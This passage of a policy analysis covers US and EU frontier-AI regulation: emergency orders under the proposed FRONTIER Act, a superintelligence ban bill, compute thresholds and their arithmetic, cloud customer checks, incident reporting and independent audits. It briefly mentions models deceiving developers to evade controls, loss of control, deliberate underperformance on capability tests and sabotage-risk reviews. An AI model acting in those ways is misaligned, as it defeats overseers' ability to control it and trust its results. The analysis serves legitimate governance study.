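The secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement and without a full technical assessment. Before that, the developer would normally receive a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last no more than 45 days. The developer could request a hearing during the first ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

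To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one ended. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly, each time with a new finding based on the latest facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the restrictions would continue unless the court suspended them.

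Under an order, a developer could lose the use of its model for six weeks before a court considered anything except a constitutional challenge, and for up to 135 days before the secretary had to renew it. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

A permit and an emergency order nevertheless place the burden of proof on different sides.

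| Question | Deployment licence, 2023 design | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The developer applies | The secretary issues an order |
| Who must prove what? | The developer shows that it meets safety standards | The secretary shows adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| When? | Before wide release, and for as long as the licence lasts | At any stage, once officials learn of the danger |
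| What if nobody acts? | The model stays unreleased | The developer can release the model |
| How long does the decision last? | Until the licence ends or the regulator revokes it | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |

The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a model sometimes gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but experts disagree about whether it would help a beginner. A licensing authority could withhold approval until the developer had run more tests, or approve the model with conditions. The commerce secretary could stop the developer only with enough evidence to call the danger imminent.

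An emergency order may also come too late. If a developer had already published the weights, the secretary could stop it from distributing more copies but could not recover the existing ones. To give officials earlier warning, the bill would require the largest developers' licensed auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

The history of drug regulation suggests that a power to remove products can develop into a permit system. Carpenter and Ezell noted that in 1906 Congress gave the federal government the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, decades before most drugs needed approval. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after regulatory crises and advances in science, and in 1962 Congress required proof that drugs worked. They did not claim that AI regulation would follow the same path, and they warned that learning from experience is a poor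 strategy if the first disaster is too large to recover from.

The FRONTIER Act could make that path harder to follow. Its preemption clause appears to prevent states from requiring outside approval to train or release a model when the requirement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The act's emergency procedure would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could still pass a licensing law later, but states could not try licensing first.

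### Blocking releases and banning superintelligence

In September 2026, senators discussed a power to block releases and were also considering a duty to demonstrate reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The blocking power came closer to licensing, especially alongside that duty. A developer that had to show evidence of its precautions before a release would be in much the same position as a licence applicant. But the reports did not describe a general requirement to wait for approval, and Stan noted that the negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

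Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went well beyond licensing and proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to regulate it, ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They proposed it amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced work, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

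*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that people could easily modify to reach this level, and AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. No developer could obtain permission to build such a system. Individuals who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

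Development of other advanced AI would pause until the department was operating and had established rules and procedures for reviewing models. This would be a licensing system if the procedures required the department to approve each model, but the sponsors' summary does not specify whether they would.

The pause would deal with the readiness objection by making companies wait while the government recruited staff and wrote standards. A slow or underfunded department could hold up useful and harmless work for years. The definition of superintelligence is also a problem, because "match" is a lower standard than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The ban might cover models that companies already sell, depending on which humans and how many tasks a court used for comparison.

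## Compute thresholds and registration of training runs

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, whereas most other laws and bills on frontier AI use the amount of computation needed to train a model. That amount is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and few companies can afford the largest runs.

### Calculating training compute

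A language model has parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. It learns them from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Engineers commonly use this approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

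Estimating the run's cost takes a few more assumptions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of that maximum, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. At $1.80 per chip-hour, it would cost about $125 million, not counting salaries and earlier experiments.

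In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) assumed the same hourly price, which they called rather optimistic, and estimated a cost of $70 million. Their total implies about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to do nearly twice as much useful work per hour as in the other estimate. On either estimate, the cost excludes most universities and start-ups.

The formula does not specify which computation counts, and in 2024 there was no standard method for deciding. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run on a large general dataset. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most 14% in the general-purpose models they knew of. But the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the FRONTIER Act would count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The choice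 matters near the threshold. If a model used 9.5 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and another 10% in reinforcement learning, it would exceed 10^26 only if both counted.

### Registering runs and checking cloud customers

A government also needs some way to find out that a developer has crossed the threshold. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a monitoring system that could support either a duty to report large training runs or a requirement for advance approval. It has three parts:

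- Specialized AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the portion of the model in their memory.
- The developer would keep a record of each run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would sample some chips and check that the recorded training could have produced the saved copies.
- Countries that make the chips would track them, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Shavit wanted inspectors to do this without seeing the developer's trade secrets, and presented the design as a set of open technical problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. The system would also miss small training runs and could not stop anyone from copying a finished model.

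Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check customers before their computing use reached the threshold. This would build on existing practice, since many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which bill by the hour and so already have the figures needed to estimate a customer's total computation. The cloud company would verify the customer's identity, directors and main owners, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would also keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

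The idea comes from banking, which also shows how such a scheme can fail. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could similarly divide a training project among several cloud companies. Those companies could detect this by comparing records, but antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance. Weak enforcement could also undermine the scheme. Regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

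Cloud companies also have difficulty telling whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Both can use large numbers of chips, and some providers deliberately prevent themselves from seeing customers' data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how a customer connects its chips, since the pattern tends to differ between the two uses.

Microsoft had itself called for customer checks, and the scheme could have helped the government verify whether companies were keeping the White House commitments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more cautious about such proposals, describing many of its policy mechanisms as "sketches" and warning that some approaches could centralize control over an important technology.

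Lawmakers have mostly not required cloud providers to check their customers. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, SB 1047 would have required checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and the Commerce Department proposed a rule with a similar limit. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the FRONTIER Act summary from Trahan's office lists no such checks.

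### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing work on a covered model, explain how they were protecting its weights, and share their red-teaming results.

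The duty to report test results did not require anyone to run tests, but Heim and Koessler thought it put strong pressure on companies to do so, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

Biden imposed these duties without Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to secure the country's defence, according to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. But a later president could revoke his executive order just as quickly, and Donald Trump did so on taking office in January 2025.

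The order lasted less than 15 months. By July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the order's general threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above that threshold in a widely used public database was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the revocation. xAI may still have had to report the training, since the duty covered runs in progress.

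### The thresholds lawmakers chose

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has systemic risk, though its developer can try to rebut this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria including the quality of its training data and the number of its users.

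SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act again used the American threshold of 10^26 operations. So did a 2025 bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese scholars has also proposed a compute threshold.

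American lawmakers then added financial tests so that the heaviest duties would fall only on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $125 million in 2024 would cost about $33 million four years later, and many more companies could exceed the compute threshold. The $500 million revenue test in SB 53 would still exempt the small companies among them from most duties.

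Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and the FRONTIER Act partly corrects for this with a spending test. The test counts money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the company treats it as an expense for tax. The bill's financial tests apply afresh each month, so a growing company could enter a higher tier before its financial year ends.

### Registration of developers, not training runs

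Under the text of the FRONTIER Act published by Trahan's office, a large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department. The statement would name the company, its offices, its main contacts and its significant owners. A private company would have to name everyone who has a stake of 5% or more or had one in the previous five years. The company would renew the statement annually and pay a fee, and the department would publish a list of registered developers.

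A developer would file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners, but it would not have to prove that its model is safe, as it would under a licence. The proposal also falls short of the registration that researchers discussed in 2023, because the developer would not have to report when it plans to start a large training run, how much compute it will use or what it expects the model to do.

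| Measure | What the developer tells the government | When |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training activity, protection of weights and red-teaming results | While planning or carrying out the work |
| EU AI Act | That a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold | Within two weeks |
| New York and Illinois laws | Ownership and business details of large developers | Kept up to date |
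| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Ownership, offices and contacts of large developers | Annually, and after important changes |

The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information after something has gone wrong. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The June draft had allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, the same as California. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

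- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that only the second entry requires any harm. The entry on deception is new, since the Future of Privacy Forum found nothing like it in the June draft. Members of the public could also file reports, and large developers would send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

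Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would go further by requiring reports of near misses, in which developers avoided serious harm only by luck, for example because a user lacked the skill or intention to cause it. Officials would set the deadline for the first report. Near-miss reporting was among the more popular ideas in the 2023 expert survey.

### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

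Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds as governments were using them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26. Much smaller models already caused some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data. Better data and training methods had also allowed small models to outperform larger ones. One of Hooker's examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 22 times as many parameters.

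The comparison is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the parameter counts suggest, because training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The formula gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, or about five times as many. The better model still used less compute, which supports Hooker's argument.

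Heim and Koessler agreed that compute was a very crude proxy for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors, fewer errors tend to make it more capable, and greater capability tends to make it riskier, but none of these links is exact. They defended thresholds only as a first filter to find the models that deserve closer examination. Regulators would then use tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needed. Their case depends largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

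| Measure | Available before training? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the planned model and data | Tracks risk only roughly |
| Tests of capabilities | Only as unreliable forecasts | Developers can choose favourable tests, and a model can underperform on purpose |
| Effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods | Only as unreliable forecasts | Researchers have not agreed on a reference point, and checking may expose trade secrets |
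| Number of users | No | Misses models that a company has not released |

The disagreement is therefore partly about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. A mistake does little harm if the consequence is a notification, and much more if it is a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register above a threshold has practically negligible risks, while limits on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis. Heim and Koessler thought both the executive order and the EU AI Act mostly used their thresholds in the right way.

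Their reply does not deal with dangerous models that fall below the threshold. A first filter is useful only if the models it excludes are mostly safe. Hooker proposed a threshold that would be adjusted each year to the range of models released, and an index combining several measures of risk. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from Cohere, whose research lab Hooker led, also called for moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. An index might catch more of the risky models, but regulators would have to agree on tests and weights for each measure, and some results would be available only after training.

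### Capable models below the threshold

Reasoning models have strengthened Hooker's objection. They work through a problem in many steps before answering, so a user can often get better results by using more computation at run time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could therefore become as powerful as one above it. The gains are limited, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time computation. But simply adding run-time computation to the threshold would not fix the problem, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

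The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. The standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a reasoning model that it released in January 2025 and reported to be about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. Eight months earlier, Heim and Koessler had predicted that improvements after pre-training would be unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

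Developers can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a large "teacher" model and using its outputs to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains how the student could remain under 10^25, but notes that the EU could still classify it by other means. The American thresholds have no such alternative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, so a company can improve someone else's model while using far less compute of its own than the threshold.

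Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that, for language models, these improvements have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. If that rate continued for three years after October 2023, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26 model from that month with a sixteenth of the compute, about 6 × 10^24. A model as capable as those the executive order was meant to cover would then fall below even the EU threshold.

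If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but they could only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold if the aim is to keep covering the same abilities. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold.

There are also arguments for raising thresholds. Testing may show that models above them are harmless, or society may get better at defending against what those models can do. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025, and forecasts much higher numbers by the end of 2028.

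| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80 models, so the pace is very uncertain. Both forecasts rely on a database that leaves out many lesser-known models. They also count models rather than companies, and one company may train several.

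Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold would cover a much more stable number of models. Their median forecast was that a law covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a number a regulator could plan its staffing around. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, so a new model with the same compute and dangerous abilities as one covered last year could fall outside the rules. A relative threshold suits a regulator monitoring the most advanced work, while a fixed or falling one is better for tracking a particular danger.

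Outsiders would have trouble checking any of these thresholds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, so anyone applying the formula to these models must estimate both inputs.

### Why the pledges compared models with their rivals

The White House commitments could have used a compute threshold to define which models they covered, without any new law. Instead, the text defined coverage by comparing new models with GPT-4 and its peers.

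Naming existing models was compatible with setting a compute threshold. Egan and Heim, who supported a threshold, suggested setting it initially at the amount of compute used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Unlike the White House, they wanted to turn the comparison with existing models into a quantity that a cloud company could measure.

Companies may have avoided committing to a compute threshold because they wanted to keep training details secret. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10^25. Outsiders had to estimate the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A threshold based on GPT-4 would have given rivals a clue to how OpenAI trained it. A round number such as 10^26 would have revealed less, though a company that announced its model was covered would still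 have disclosed something about the model's size.

The drafters also had a reasonable case for comparing models' abilities. Regulators cared about compute only as a sign of what a model could do, so "more powerful overall" described their concern more directly, but nobody had agreed how to measure it. At first, a threshold of 10^26 would also have covered no more than the chosen wording did, since no public model was known to exceed it before February 2025. If the Seoul commitments had used that figure, they might not have applied to any released model until then.

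Lack of readiness is a weak explanation for the missing compute threshold. The executive order had set one almost seven months before companies signed at Seoul, even without a standard way to measure compute. Some developers were also using compute in their own safety policies. Heim and Koessler cite those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of using effective compute to decide when to retest a model.

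The need for company consent is a better explanation, but mainly for the omission of the duties attached to a threshold. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 but responded favourably to SB 53, although both bills used a threshold of 10^26 operations. If the number itself had been the obstacle, the companies should have objected to both bills. A company that accepts a threshold in a law with light duties might still have resisted one in a pledge, because a threshold would have made it easier to prove that the company had broken its promise. No public account of the 2023 negotiations mentions an argument over a figure, so officials, who had a month to produce a text, may also never have proposed one.

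## Mandatory independent audits

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, and independent audits are one way for officials to find out what those developers are doing. But people use the word "audit" for at least three kinds of work, and a law that requires one kind may do little to provide the others.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

| Type of check | Question | Main evidence |
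|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What can this model do, and do its safeguards work? | The model itself |
| Compliance audit | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Records, interviews and internal controls |
| Adequacy assessment | Is the framework good enough to keep risk acceptably low? | The framework, test results and outside knowledge of the danger |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that scores above 90% on a multiple-choice test about dangerous viruses. Its new model scores 84%. The safety team records the result, a senior executive approves the release, and the model goes on sale. A compliance auditor checks the records against the framework, finds that the company followed every step, and passes it.

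An adequacy assessor could fail the company on the same records. If experienced virologists score about 60% on those questions, the company has set its threshold so high that a model can beat the experts and still go on sale. The questions also test the model's knowledge, while the greater danger may be its ability to help a beginner fix a failed experiment. An outside tester could investigate that by watching beginners use the model, but the framework does not call for such a test, so a compliance auditor would have no reason to object if the company did not run one.

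Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two kinds of review to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but takes much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

Researchers had drawn similar distinctions before the White House pledge. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues proposed auditing at three layers. Governance audits examine a developer's procedures, model audits test a model after its main training but before release, and application audits examine the products that companies build on it. Findings at each layer inform audits at the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model often invents facts, the auditor of a medical chatbot built on it can check for that problem. American frontier laws concentrate on governance and cover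 little about applications.

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read the answers has "black-box" access. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. A model may refuse every dangerous request an auditor thinks of and still comply with one the auditor missed.

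The 2024 paper "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommended giving auditors two kinds of access beyond querying the model. "White-box" access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. Auditors can use it to search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or to fine-tune the model and see what abilities its refusals conceal. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests, which help auditors decide where to look.

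Giving auditors wider access to a valuable model gives more people a chance to leak or steal it. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises, or through software that lets them run tests without copying the weights.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the type of check. A compliance auditor can do much of the work with documents and interviews, but an adequacy assessor who cannot examine the model has to trust the company's test results. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an official text from before the final one, gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. The company may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require auditors to read the material on site. The FRONTIER Act also gives auditors access to staff and computer systems.

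The bill does not specify whether access to systems includes the weights or permission to fine-tune, so that would depend on regulations or on negotiation between the auditor and the company.

Access also depends on whether an auditor works inside or outside the company. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared AI with financial, environmental and health regulation in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). A company's own reviewers can see a lot but share its interests, while outsiders are more independent but often lack access and may face retaliation. The researchers favoured an oversight board to accredit auditors, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make developers accountable unless governments paid close attention to how the surrounding institutions were designed.

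### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they pay the firms that decide, and this has caused serious problems.

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act gave independent directors the choice of auditor and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

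*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) suggests that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. It describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much each contributed.

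Neither Illinois nor the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act adopted this arrangement. In both texts, the developer hires and pays its compliance auditor. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules prevent a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year.

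The company also controls much of what the public sees of the audit. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. Some secrecy is necessary, but an embarrassing finding about weak safeguards could easily fall into one of these categories.

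### Reviews that companies arranged themselves

Some developers were already using outside testers when British officials called the audit market "nascent" in October 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether early versions could act autonomously and acquire resources. The testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the version that OpenAI released.

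Anthropic later promised something closer to a compliance audit. In its October 2024 safety policy, the company said it would commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A year later METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed with the main conclusion but criticized parts of the reasoning, so its review partly served as an adequacy assessment.

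More conventional auditors also began assessing AI companies. In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI. Amazon's cloud business announced in November 2024 that it had been certified, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Certification shows that a company has a system for managing risk, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

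These examples weaken the argument that audits were not ready. By the Seoul summit, a signatory could have promised to seek certification under the new ISO standard. Promising to pass an adequacy assessment would have been much harder, because nobody had agreed what level of risk was acceptable or how to measure it.

### Audit rules in Europe and the states

Under California's SB 1047, an auditor would have checked each year whether a company was complying with the bill's main safety duties, which included taking reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The auditor would have had to make some judgement about the quality of the company's safeguards as well as its paperwork.

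As passed, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit.

The EU code of practice focuses on model testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searches for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, since the duty still binds companies that can find one.

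Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026).

In the engrossed text, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, explains any serious departures from them and recommends improvements. The auditor must also examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. This could reveal that a company's safety team has no real authority to delay a release. But each company chooses its own risk thresholds, so the developer in the virus example would probably pass.

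Virginia has so far only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked the commission to examine whether to create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider a scheme for licensing IVOs. The companion act, *CHAPTER 426*, set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report.

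California took up the subject again in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency must by 2028 develop criteria and procedures for designating IVOs. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). California is therefore building a system to approve auditors before requiring audits, while Illinois required audits first.

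### The idea behind verification organizations

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would choose an outcome, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license private regulators to find the best way to achieve it. These regulators would compete for business and could update their methods faster than a legislature could amend a law. King traces the IVO model to this proposal.

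A staff member at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, gave a different history in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, writing that he and his colleagues had developed the model a decade earlier. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the California bill. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act but asked for more government power to make companies fix problems early. It says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial stake. But its praise is not an independent assessment, because it wants its own idea to succeed.

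The April 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it.

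The change removed a serious conflict of interest. If a certificate protects a company from lawsuits, the company has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a mistake by the certifier could leave victims without compensation.

### The federal proposals

Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check whether large developers followed their own frameworks and whether those frameworks were adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the requirement would expire after three years.

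Under the FRONTIER Act, a competent third party without a licence could carry out the compliance audit, but only a licensed IVO could assess adequacy.

| Measure | Who must hire an outside checker | What the checker examines | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Annually from 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the riskiest models, with exceptions | The model | When assessing a model's risks |
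| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance | Annually from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, if a company asks | No schedule |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance and adequacy | Every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | All in this tier | Compliance | Annually |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | All in this tier | Compliance and adequacy | Annually for compliance; adequacy reports at least every six months |

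The IVO would send each adequacy report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was good enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to report that within a week. Officials could also order extra assessments and challenge redactions in the report's public version.

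To make these judgements, an IVO would need a definition of "adequate". Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard would be very hard to apply. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people, the expected loss is 0.1 lives a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is ten lives a year. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, and the IVO would also have to estimate benefits such as new medicines, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

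An unfavorable assessment would not automatically stop a release. The IVO would recommend corrective action, and regulations would determine when it was compulsory. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders only for imminent catastrophic risks, so Fathom's request for earlier powers covers cases where an IVO finds a serious weakness but no immediate danger.

The bill makes some allowance for a shortage of qualified organizations. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first one able to take a client. If no organization ever qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The ordinary compliance audit has no such condition and would be due a year after the bill became law.

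### Company support and industry opposition

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported mandatory audits by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law and the two California laws, according to MLex (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation proposed writing recent state laws, including SB 315, into federal law.

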